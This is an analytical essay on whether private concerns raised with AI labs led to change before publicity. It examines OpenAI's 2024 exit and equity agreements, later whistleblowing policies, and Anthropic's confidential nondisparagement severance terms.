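# Cases where concerns raised privately with AI labs changed nothing until made public

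## The claim, and what evidence for it would look like

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Current and former staff and outside researchers sometimes find something they think a lab should change, such as a product that harms users, a safety promise running late, a military contract or a clause in an employment agreement. Many tell the company first. Since 2024, a number of them have said that this achieved nothing, and that the company acted only after a newspaper, a court filing or an open letter exposed the matter. The best-known example is OpenAI's exit agreements. Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had backtracked from a policy that threatened to claw back stock options from departing employees who did not cooperate.

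Outsiders have trouble checking such accounts because the labs hold most of the relevant information. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks of their systems with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They said staff could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They thought ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

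### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that AI labs make changes in response to concerns only after those concerns become public. The weak form is that publicity often achieves something that private pressure did not, such as a faster response, a larger change or the attention of someone senior enough to act.

In both forms of the claim, the private stage is the period when only the company and the people who raised a concern know of it. Publicity means that outsiders learn of the concern through the press, a forum post, an open letter, a court filing or testimony. A concession is a change in the company's conduct or rules that meets at least part of what critics asked for. An apology or explanation alone does not count.

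The strong form is easy to refute in principle, because a single real concession by a lab after private engagement alone would disprove it. The weak form is compatible with any number of such examples. It is much harder to test because it depends on what the company would have done had the concern stayed private, which nobody can observe.

The kind of change requested also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that large companies leave many useful things undone because nobody has the job of noticing them. He said a safety team can often get such changes made because no one minds. Private persuasion should work well in those cases. It is harder when the company would lose revenue, a contract or its hold over former employees, and critics mostly have those disputes in mind. If a lab quietly adopts a better testing method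 after a private request, that refutes the strong form of the claim as worded, but it is little evidence of how the lab would treat a complaint about its largest customer.

### Who holds which view, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, comes close to making the strong form of the claim. In June 2026 he called public pressure "the only thing that's going to rein in" the big AI companies. Alexander Turner quotes the remark in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), his account of resigning as a research scientist there.

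*Safety researchers should take public stance*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, urged safety staff at the labs to say openly that they would prefer a ban on building human-level or superhuman AI to the current race. In the discussion below it, Nanda declined. He argued that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence inside the lab. He did not expect anyone to lose their job over it, since that would create a martyr. He worried instead that senior figures would come to see safety researchers as a group as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less on the decisions where their advice counted. He recommended an internal memo or frank comments in company-wide chat channels for anyone who wanted to shift opinion within a lab.

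Nate Soares, who had co-written a book arguing for a global halt, answered that silence misleads outsiders, because policymakers who hear lab researchers sounding calm conclude that somebody has the danger under control. A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind went further, saying that strategies of internal influence "tend to do very little long-term". The commenter argued that most people in an institution follow what the people around them say and seldom act on their own beliefs. A few who speak honestly in public can therefore sway the rest, while those who work quietly may reinforce the taboo against speaking out.

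The two camps are closer than this suggests. Soares agreed that for a researcher without a public profile, earnestly trying to change the culture inside was probably even better than a public statement, and Nanda had signed the 2024 open letter. The discussion was also about a call to stop the whole race, a far bigger request than most of the concerns people bring to a lab. Both sides argued mainly from experience and from their picture of how large organisations behave. Their reasons also apply to smaller disputes, but they aren't evidence of how those disputes usually end.

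The forum post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) raises a different worry about publicity. It argues that the public vilification of OpenAI was probably harmful to safety on balance, and that critics focused on OpenAI partly because its widely available products and statements made it an easier target than other labs. If so, heavy public criticism could teach companies to disclose less, and that harm would not show up in any single case where publicity produced a concession.

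The open letter's signers accepted that staff should raise concerns privately first, once an adequate anonymous process exists for reaching the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that concerns should get a hearing without anyone having to trust the company to handle them by itself. To hold this view, it is enough to think that companies sometimes ignore private warnings and that outsiders cannot tell when.

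### The private routes into a lab

The most common route for raising a concern is presumably through a manager or an internal channel. Nanda told Wiblin that a company of more than a thousand or so people delegates its decisions, and that a disputed question goes up level by level until it reaches someone who can settle it. Most of the safety staff who have an impact at DeepMind do so indirectly, by giving evidence or finished code to a few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of the organisation. When this works, the result looks from outside like any other product or policy decision, while a failed attempt leaves only a memo or a chat thread on the company's own systems, which staff usually may not share.

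Complaints about management naturally go to the board of directors, which can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. But board minutes are confidential, and outsiders tend to see them only when litigation forces their release. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked the labs for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, which suggests its signers didn't think a satisfactory one already existed.

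Staff letters and petitions leave more of a record, because many people hold a copy. Turner marked one petition "not public", but the New York Times reported on it anyway. Such a leak ends the private stage, whatever the signers intended. Even then, the public may learn little about who signed or how management replied. Several OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who also signed it and was cited in the NZ Herald. That letter was meant to be published, and people who sign an internal petition have even less reason to let their names circulate.

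Researchers outside the company usually email an address for security reports or someone they know on the staff. The established custom in computer security is for the finder to tell the vendor first and wait an agreed period before publishing. A company that fixes the flaw may credit the finder or say nothing. If the company never answers, the only record of the report is the sender's own email, so the public learns of it only if the sender writes about it.

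The last route is through government testers. Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, under agreements with the developers. They give the developer their detailed findings, while the public generally gets a summary in the institute's own report or in the model card, the developer's description of a model and its safety testing.

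Testers, like anyone whose influence depends on trust, have another reason to be discreet. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes it in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), an essay about lobbying governments, where the incentive is the same. About 70% of the centre's work consists of private memos and letters, each addressed to a single policymaker. This work stays invisible because it is meant to build a trusted channel, which an adviser would put at risk by claiming credit in public. One reader objected that such work has no correction loop, because nobody can criticise it or see it fail, and poor advisers don't lose their reputations. For the same reason, people who say they achieved a great deal in private are as hard to check as people who say they were ignored.

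In the same essay, the author partly agrees with a colleague's suggestion that outside pressure made it possible for insiders to push for change at all, noting that press coverage of AI risk had made it easier to gain access in many cases. A lab may likewise accept a private request because of a past scandal or the fear of another, which complicates the search for purely private successes.

### Five questions for every case

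Given how little the private routes leave behind, a case needs to answer five questions before it can count for or against the claim:

1. What did people raise, with whom, and when?
2. How did the company answer?
3. What became public?
4. What changed, and on what date?
5. What else could explain the change?

A specific request to someone with the power to grant it tests private pressure much better than general unease voiced to a colleague. The company also needs time to act, so a case where the newspaper story appears a week after the private warning shows hardly anything about what private pressure can do. It also matters whether the company stayed silent, refused, or promised to look into the matter, since a company that made a promise may have begun work before the story appeared.

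Public disclosures often contain more than people raised in private. For example, an employee might complain about one clause of a contract, and a newspaper might then print the entire contract. If the company rewrites it, the reason could be embarrassment, or a senior executive could have read the text for the first time. Publicity adds both pressure and information, and a better internal channel could in principle have supplied the information.

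People usually credit publicity with a change because the change came afterward, but the order of events can mislead. Suppose an engineer warns her manager in March about a faulty safeguard, a newspaper runs the story in June, and the company announces a fix in July. The company may have shelved the warning until the reporter called. It may instead have spent the spring building the fix and been halfway done when the article ran, or a customer may have sued in May and the company's lawyers insisted on a fix. The lawsuit and the work already under way are confounds, meaning other events that could explain a concession credited to publicity. The warning, article and announcement come in the same order in all three versions, so choosing between them requires further evidence, such as a plan dated before the article or a fix that follows the article's complaints point by point.

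### Grades of evidence

The evidence for a private stage falls into four grades.

| Grade | What the account rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Internal emails, memos, contracts or minutes that have become public | Whoever released them chose which ones to release |
| Testimony | A named person's account, or a statement under oath | The witness may have a stake in the dispute, and others who were present may owe the company silence |
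| Anonymous sources | Unnamed people speaking to reporters | Readers cannot judge the source's position or motives |
| None | No account of a private stage at all | The case cannot show that private pressure failed |

Sworn testimony is somewhat stronger evidence than an essay or an interview because lying under oath carries a penalty. Named accounts not given under oath vary a good deal in how openly they state their limits. Turner, who declined to quote anyone's private words without permission, told readers that they could not verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weight them accordingly. A low evidence grade does not mean that nothing happened, because confidentiality agreements would leave little on record even if every complaint were true.

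The grades apply only to whether the private stage happened as described. Whether publicity caused the concession is a separate judgement, though people often confuse the two. Published emails may prove beyond doubt that a company received a warning and did not act on it, but if a lawsuit was filed in the same month, it is impossible to say what finally led the company to change course. In other cases, a company reverses a policy within days of a news story, with no other apparent cause, but nobody can show that anyone had complained beforehand. Such a case is good evidence that publicity works, but it provides no evidence that private pressure fails.

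The judgement about cause will usually be the less certain of the two. The most useful evidence would be a comparison with similar complaints that never became public, but the cases we know of differ systematically from those we don't, which would bias the comparison. The company's own explanation is of limited use, because executives have a motive to deny that they gave in to the press, and occasionally a motive to credit their critics with a change they had already planned.

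## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity. They tend to regard vested equity, the part they have already earned, as permanently theirs. But OpenAI, then worth more than $80 billion, was a private company, so shareholders could not sell on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale in which current and former staff can sell shares to investors. OpenAI had held three since 2021, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Someone who left the company could therefore own shares worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell them without OpenAI's cooperation.

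### How the terms worked

When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a packet of termination documents. One was a separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. In it, the company told employees that to keep their vested "units", its form of employee equity, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days".

Employers commonly pay severance in return for a general release, a contract in which the signer gives up the right to bring legal claims against the other party. OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned, and it asked for more than a release. The journalist Kelsey Piper disclosed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), the first of Vox's two reports, that signers also agreed to lifelong nondisparagement, a promise not to criticise the company. This agreement was itself secret, so even admitting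 that it existed broke it. Anyone who broke it owed OpenAI whatever damages the company suffered as a result.

OpenAI's first threat to people who didn't sign was to cancel their vested equity. The authority to do this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages staff shares, under which departing employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and it had full discretion over who took part in tender offers.

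OpenAI's second threat, to exclude leavers from future tender offers, relied on that discretion. An excluded leaver would keep the shares but be unable to sell them. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could therefore still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The agreement might not have held up in court. Under general contract law, a new promise usually needs something new in exchange to be binding, and a lawyer later told one former employee that the whole document was probably unenforceable. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But few people would risk several million dollars on winning in court, and most of those who left signed.

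### What leavers raised in private

Former employees gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents, including some of their correspondence with the company. In two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, short of the 60 days in the separation letter. In spring 2024, one departing employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", and that "we're just doing things by the book".

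A third departing employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity, but warned in the next set of papers that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning. This exchange is the best evidence that private pressure failed, because the objection was specific, was backed by a lawyer, and evidently reached someone who could change the paperwork, yet the new papers still contained a threat.

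Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. He believed this cost him his equity, about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, although he still owed it ordinary confidentiality.

All four were dealing with their own contracts. None of the published documents contains a complaint to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or to the board that the policy was wrong and should end for everybody. The staff complaints on record came later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described employees raising concerns after Vox's first report. One person who resigned in early June wrote in a company-wide chat channel that the news had left them "shocked and angered", according to CNBC. Many current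 staff seem not to have known about the terms. They would have learned of them only on leaving, and anyone who signed had promised not to warn the others.

Published documents, the highest grade on the scale of evidence set out earlier, show that individual departing employees objected and that the company rebuffed them. There is no account of a general complaint to leadership, which puts that claim at the lowest grade. The popular version of this case, in which staff protested and leadership ignored them until the press arrived, therefore goes further than the record. The documents are also a selection, since a departing employee who got an extension without trouble had little reason to send the emails to a journalist.

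### Six days in May

Vox published its first report on Friday 17 May 2024, days after two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI did not comment in time for publication, but a spokesperson then sent a statement saying the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a nondisparagement agreement. People close to the company told Vox that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When Vox asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

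On 18 May, Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". He promised that OpenAI would take nobody's vested equity and said that it was already changing the paperwork. He added that former employees worried about their old agreements could contact him. The promise on equity was a partial concession, but hundreds of people who had signed were still bound to lifelong silence unless they each came forward.

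Vox published the documents in a second report on 22 May. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, three times. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into them without his knowledge and received no direct answer. His signatures make it harder to accept that he did not know about the clauses, though they do not prove he read them, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers give them. Kwon had signed the separation letter that contained the threat in plain language.

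The same day, Altman, Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, whose signature was on the release, took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI told staff that it would delete nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so on those terms Kokotajlo would keep his equity too.

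Users of an online forum compiled an incomplete list of more than 500 former OpenAI employees who might have signed an exit agreement. Around the beginning of June, only five of them had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from it. The compilers suspected that OpenAI hadn't written to everyone. They were especially worried about former staff who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations, where a hidden promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a conflict of interest.

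Piper thought the release was much wider. She told the compilers that about half a dozen former employees she interviewed before the change had since confirmed their release, as had many others. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. Those who left earlier did not reliably get the email, but the personnel department released them if they asked.

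One former employee explained why so few had spoken up. OpenAI had emailed to release them from the promise not to criticise the company, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they asked for permission before mentioning either. Others received a broader assurance that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement. The figure of five is therefore a poor guide to how many people OpenAI had released. Piper's evidence is better, although she too depended on former staff contacting her.

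### The tender-offer rules

The May release did not settle the second threat, that OpenAI could bar people from selling their shares. Vox had called on the company to promise not to do this to anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising it. A spokesperson replied only that former employees had "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change.

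In late May, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude current or former staff from tender offers under any circumstances, and whether it could force former staff to sell at "fair market value". He had received no answer by 11 June, when CNBC published its story on the share sales. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

CNBC found that former employees had usually sold their shares months after current ones. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million in shares, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Those who had joined competitors could not take part in the official offers and had to sell through separate transactions. OpenAI explained in an internal document that it had to give all participants in an offer the same information, which had included confidential financial details.

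CNBC also reported a clause that let the company buy out a former employee at fair market value whenever it chose. This was alarming because employees had told the tax authorities, when they received their units, that the fair market value was $0. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell back shares at that price.

OpenAI changed the rules about a week later in a document posted to its equity software, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people at competitors could take part. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the forced buyout and to revise the documents accordingly. Current employees kept priority if holders wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. The new document did not mention donation rounds, in which OpenAI had let current staff give shares to charity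 and claim the tax benefit.

The change lasted. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened its rules for its tender offer that December. Clark reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (2025) that former employees were again among the sellers in a $6 billion share sale planned for the following summer.

This episode is a more direct test of private pressure than the events of May. Someone emailed OpenAI a precise question and got no reply for about two weeks. Within days of an investigative news report, the company granted most of what he wanted. The test is imperfect, though, because two weeks is a short time to rewrite the rules of a share scheme, and the clawback story was already in the news when he sent the email.

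Other explanations are possible. In April the Federal Trade Commission had voted to ban agreements that stop workers from joining competitors or penalise them for it, and the ban was then due to take effect in September. Two lawyers told CNBC that OpenAI's treatment of people at rival companies could be open to legal challenge. That risk could explain why OpenAI let those people into the official offers, but it hardly explains why OpenAI gave every former employee the same sales limit. OpenAI had also announced a new finance chief, Sarah Friar, the day before CNBC's story, and she may have wanted the matter settled.

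### Was OpenAI already fixing the problem?

Kwon gave the main reason to question the credit that Vox received. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the equity provision had existed since 2019, but wrote, "The team did catch this ~month ago." He took the blame for it not being caught sooner. He sent the message in the days after the first report, so the team would have noticed the provision around the middle or end of April.

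If Kwon was right, OpenAI may have been preparing a fix before any reporter contacted it. Altman's apology on 18 May supports this, since he said a revision was under way, as does Kwon's later public statement that "We have been working to fix this as quickly as possible." A month is not long for lawyers to revise an equity scheme, especially when the same terms appear in exit letters, releases and incorporation papers.

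On the other hand, both men were speaking after the story had broken and had a strong interest in saying that the work had already begun. Nobody has published a draft, memo or instruction from before 17 May that supports their account. The spokesperson who first answered Vox did not mention a revision, even when Piper asked directly whether the policy had changed. The company could also have dropped the threat to equity before new contracts were ready, simply by emailing the personnel department, but there is no sign that anyone sent such an email. The refusals to give leavers more time date from the same spring, but Vox did not give exact dates, so they may have come before the team noticed the problem.

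Even on a generous reading, Kwon was describing a narrower fix than the one OpenAI made, since his message concerned the provision that threatened equity. Neither he nor Altman claimed that the company had planned, before Vox's report, to release past signers from their promise not to criticise it. Altman's first apology offered them only a chance to contact him. The general release came after the second report and the staff meeting, and the change to tender offers came after CNBC's article. Each concession dealt with a problem that reporters had just described and the previous concession had left open, which would be unlikely if OpenAI were following a plan drawn up in April.

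Without the publicity, OpenAI would most likely have given later leavers milder paperwork at some point in 2024, and several hundred earlier leavers would have stayed silent. They could not have campaigned for their own release without breaking the agreement. Publicity was probably the reason they were released and the whole response was so fast, but it probably had less to do with the decision to stop threatening equity.

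Kokotajlo's refusal to sign may have led the team to notice the provision. No published document connects him with the discovery, but he left by about 18 April, close to the time Kwon gave for it, and the legal department would probably notice a departing employee who gave up most of his family's wealth to avoid signing a contract. If his refusal did prompt the discovery, a private objection achieved something, which would count against the strong form of the claim. But he had also spoken publicly about giving up his equity by the time of Vox's report, so early publicity could have been the prompt instead.

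### What the release left in place

People with mutual nondisparagement agreements were still bound by them. Piper named Sutskever as one, and thought that the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI probably were too. Everyone also remained bound by ordinary confidentiality, which matters more to a would-be whistleblower than nondisparagement does. A former employee released from nondisparagement can repeat and criticize what is already public, but still may not reveal what they saw inside. One former employee who had signed the release said that the threat to equity had never affected their decisions, and that confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over colleagues and collaborators did more to discourage criticism.

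Jacob Hilton, another former employee, said OpenAI deserved credit for the policy change. But in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, he wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something. He had just signed the June 2024 open letter, which asked the labs for much wider freedom to speak.

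In July the dispute moved to the right to talk to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of financial markets, and on 1 July their lawyer wrote to its chair. The Washington Post obtained the letter and reported on it on 13 July. The law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, listed four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

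- The nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where these broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement, inspect all its contracts with nondisclosure terms, and make the company tell past and present staff about their right to report. They knew OpenAI had begun to make changes. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), their letter called for an investigation of "prior NDAs" and a review of the company's current efforts to comply. The letter came after the concessions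 of May and June, so it could not have caused them. It added a legal argument that the old contracts had obstructed federal regulators, a problem that releasing people from nondisparagement would not by itself resolve.

Members of Congress then tried to get the company's promises in writing. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) of 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns publicly, such as exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI replied on 31 July, repeating that it had never cancelled vested equity and saying that it had updated the relevant documents. It did not answer the question about tender offers, which is odd because it could have cited its June rules, which already treated former staff almost equally.

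Charles Grassley, a Republican senator, had his staff request records from OpenAI twice in July. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on 1 August, more than two months after OpenAI's announcement, to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive language from its agreements and, if so, to request copies. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan then requested five items, including the employee handbook and information about a telephone line for raising concerns.

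### Later rules on raising concerns

OpenAI says it opened that line, a round-the-clock service for anonymous reports called the Integrity Line, in April 2024. If so, it opened before Vox's first report, apparently by a few weeks at most. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

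A much longer version followed in January 2026. Under this policy (OpenAI, 2026), staff may report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. This removes the kind of consent requirement that the SEC complaint alleged. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30. Its compliance team reviews AI safety concerns with subject experts and may pass them to senior management or a board committee. If the team concludes that the right people have already made the decision, the matter ends.

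AIWI had sent OpenAI an assessment of the 2024 version of the policy and discussed it with the company's leadership. AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived, much as Kwon had said of the exit papers. A California AI transparency law, which the policy cites, also required whistleblower protections. It is therefore hard to say how much of the revision came from AIWI's private advice, the new law or the 2024 scandal. AIWI still found no appeal procedure and no clear guarantee that staff could enforce the ban on retaliation in court. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

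The policy gives little protection to anyone who goes to the press. OpenAI lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct, and describes protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law grants it in limited circumstances. An employee who thinks a lawful product is dangerous can tell the compliance team or a government agency, but would risk being fired for giving confidential details to a reporter.

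Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch argued that the dismissals showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps lead AIWI, which nine months earlier had called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company.

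## Anthropic's confidential severance terms, 2024

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company describes making AI go well as its reason for existing. Around the start of July 2024, about six weeks after Vox first reported on OpenAI's secret non-disparagement agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had done something similar. He was confident, from private information, that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise.

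### What leavers signed

Anthropic put these terms in its severance agreements, which companies usually offer to people they have dismissed or laid off. A departing employee who refused to sign would lose the severance pay but keep everything they had already earned. At OpenAI, refusing put vested equity at risk. Habryka said he knew of nothing like that at Anthropic, though he thought the terms' effect on public debate was similarly bad.

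Terms like Anthropic's were common. A month before the OpenAI story, employment attorney Shen (2024) wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that nondisparagement clauses had been standard in separation agreements for years. Shen wanted companies to stop using them. One commenter on Habryka's post had received two severance templates for a startup, one from an investor and one from a law firm. Both contained nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses.

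Those templates show how a company can end up with a secret promise without meaning to. The confidentiality clause covers the whole letter, mainly to stop other employees from learning what the leaver received and asking for the same. But the letter also contains the promise not to criticise the company, so the signer cannot mention that either. If Anthropic's lawyers started from a similar template, its leaders may never have considered the combined effect. Nobody appears to have published Anthropic's agreements, so outsiders cannot check the wording as they could with OpenAI's.

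The number of people who signed is also unclear. Anthropic later said it had included nondisparagement terms in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who argues for working quietly inside labs, said he had signed a secret nondisparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022. He didn't think he was the person Habryka had in mind, and if he was right, at least two people had signed one. Another former employee, who left in June 2023, said Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. Some current employees said the same, but that is weak evidence because OpenAI's staff had also seen nothing unusual until they resigned.

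### The exchange on LessWrong

The secrecy made it hard to find out who was bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post of 30 May 2024, encouraged former OpenAI employees who were free of such agreements to say so publicly, so that continued silence from the others would suggest they were bound. The idea came from companies that regularly state they have received no secret surveillance orders and drop the statement when they receive one. Habryka's readers tried the same approach with Anthropic's staff, which prompted several of the denials.

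Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then replied. His account was new, so readers could not be sure the reply was really his, but Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on X on 4 July that it was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote, in comments collected as *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity. He said the company had since recognised that even its narrower use of these terms conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed a nondisparagement agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the old agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

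| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17–23 May | Vox exposes OpenAI's exit terms, and OpenAI starts releasing former staff |
| 30 May | A forum post asks former OpenAI staff to say whether they are bound |
| 1 June | Anthropic starts revising its standard agreements, by its own account |
| Around 1 July | Habryka writes that Anthropic used secret nondisparagement agreements |
| By 4 July | McCandlish replies, and Clark confirms the reply |
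| After the reply | Anthropic releases Nanda from his whole agreement |

Habryka disputed the part of the reply in which McCandlish had written that signers were free to disclose their agreements and that the company regretted "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". He called this a "straightforward lie", saying that the agreements he knew of explicitly barred the signer from mentioning the nondisparagement clause. Nanda confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit" that he could discuss neither its existence nor its terms. He added that he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish had not known about this.

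McCandlish wrote once more to say that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement, only that everyone was "now free" to talk about having signed one. He said Anthropic would still honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Habryka asked him to confirm that some employees had signed secret agreements, but McCandlish posted no further reply.

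Nanda's testimony shows that "unclear" was the wrong word for at least one agreement. It does not show that McCandlish meant to mislead anyone. One commenter guessed that he was genuinely confused, and that some of Anthropic's other nondisparagement agreements clearly had no secrecy clause. McCandlish, a co-founder, may also not have read a contract from two years earlier. But his second comment did not correct the first, even though a plain admission would have done the company little harm by then.

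### Nanda's release

McCandlish's first reply addressed people with safety concerns, but left open whether Anthropic might still enforce the old agreements against people with other complaints. Nanda asked about this publicly in the thread. He also asked the company to release him, and it released him from the entire agreement. He reported this in an edit to his comment and took it as a good sign, but noted that the company's position on other former employees remained unclear.

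In a narrow sense, his private request worked. The release he got covered all criticism, which was more than Anthropic had offered publicly. He did not have to argue for it at length or hire a lawyer, as one former OpenAI employee had done.

But Nanda asked after the thread had begun. By the time Anthropic released him, it had declared that such terms conflicted with its mission and was answering questions about them in front of many possible recruits. He could have reported a refusal in the same thread that day. His agreement had presumably never stopped him from raising the terms with Anthropic itself. A request in 2022 or 2023 would therefore have been a much better test of private pressure, but he has not described making one.

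How much credit publicity deserves depends on what the company's leaders knew. One commenter, who said they had no inside information, wrote that Anthropic had lifted the agreement as soon as it became aware of it. If senior people had not known about the clause, the thread mainly informed them, and a private email might have produced the same result a year earlier. If they had known and left it in place, the thread worked by embarrassing them. Nanda, who had the most reason to resent the company, leaned towards the more charitable reading and did not think Anthropic had acted that badly. Another commenter listed features that had made OpenAI's conduct especially bad, including the amount of money at stake and the threat to take away something employees believed they already owned. That commenter was not sure how far these features applied to Anthropic.

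The release also covered only one person. McCandlish told other signers with concerns to email the human resources department, so anyone else who wanted a full release apparently had to ask for it. OpenAI had already emailed most of its former employees without waiting for them to write.

### One company's exposure and another's contracts

If McCandlish gave the date correctly, Anthropic began to change its contracts on 1 June. By then OpenAI's terms had been in the news for two weeks, but nobody had publicly accused Anthropic of anything similar, so something other than publicity about Anthropic would have prompted the change.

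The publicity about OpenAI most likely prompted the review. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and its staff and recruits read the same forums, so it would have had good reason to check its own paperwork that month. The clauses had been in use since at least mid-2022 without any known revision, and the review started nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former employees. McCandlish did not name OpenAI as the reason and wrote only that Anthropic had "since recognized" the conflict with its mission. However, his remark that tying such terms to vested equity would be highly unusual shows that he had OpenAI in mind.

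The date is open to some doubt because Anthropic gave it a month later, while under criticism, and has published no memo or redrafted contract from June to support it. June 1 was also a Saturday, so the date is probably approximate. But McCandlish claimed only that the company had been working through its agreements, and his audience included current employees, some of whom might have been able to contradict him. The date is probably about right, and the evidence for it is somewhat better than for OpenAI's similar claim to have noticed its problem in April, because one Anthropic co-founder made a specific public statement and another endorsed it.

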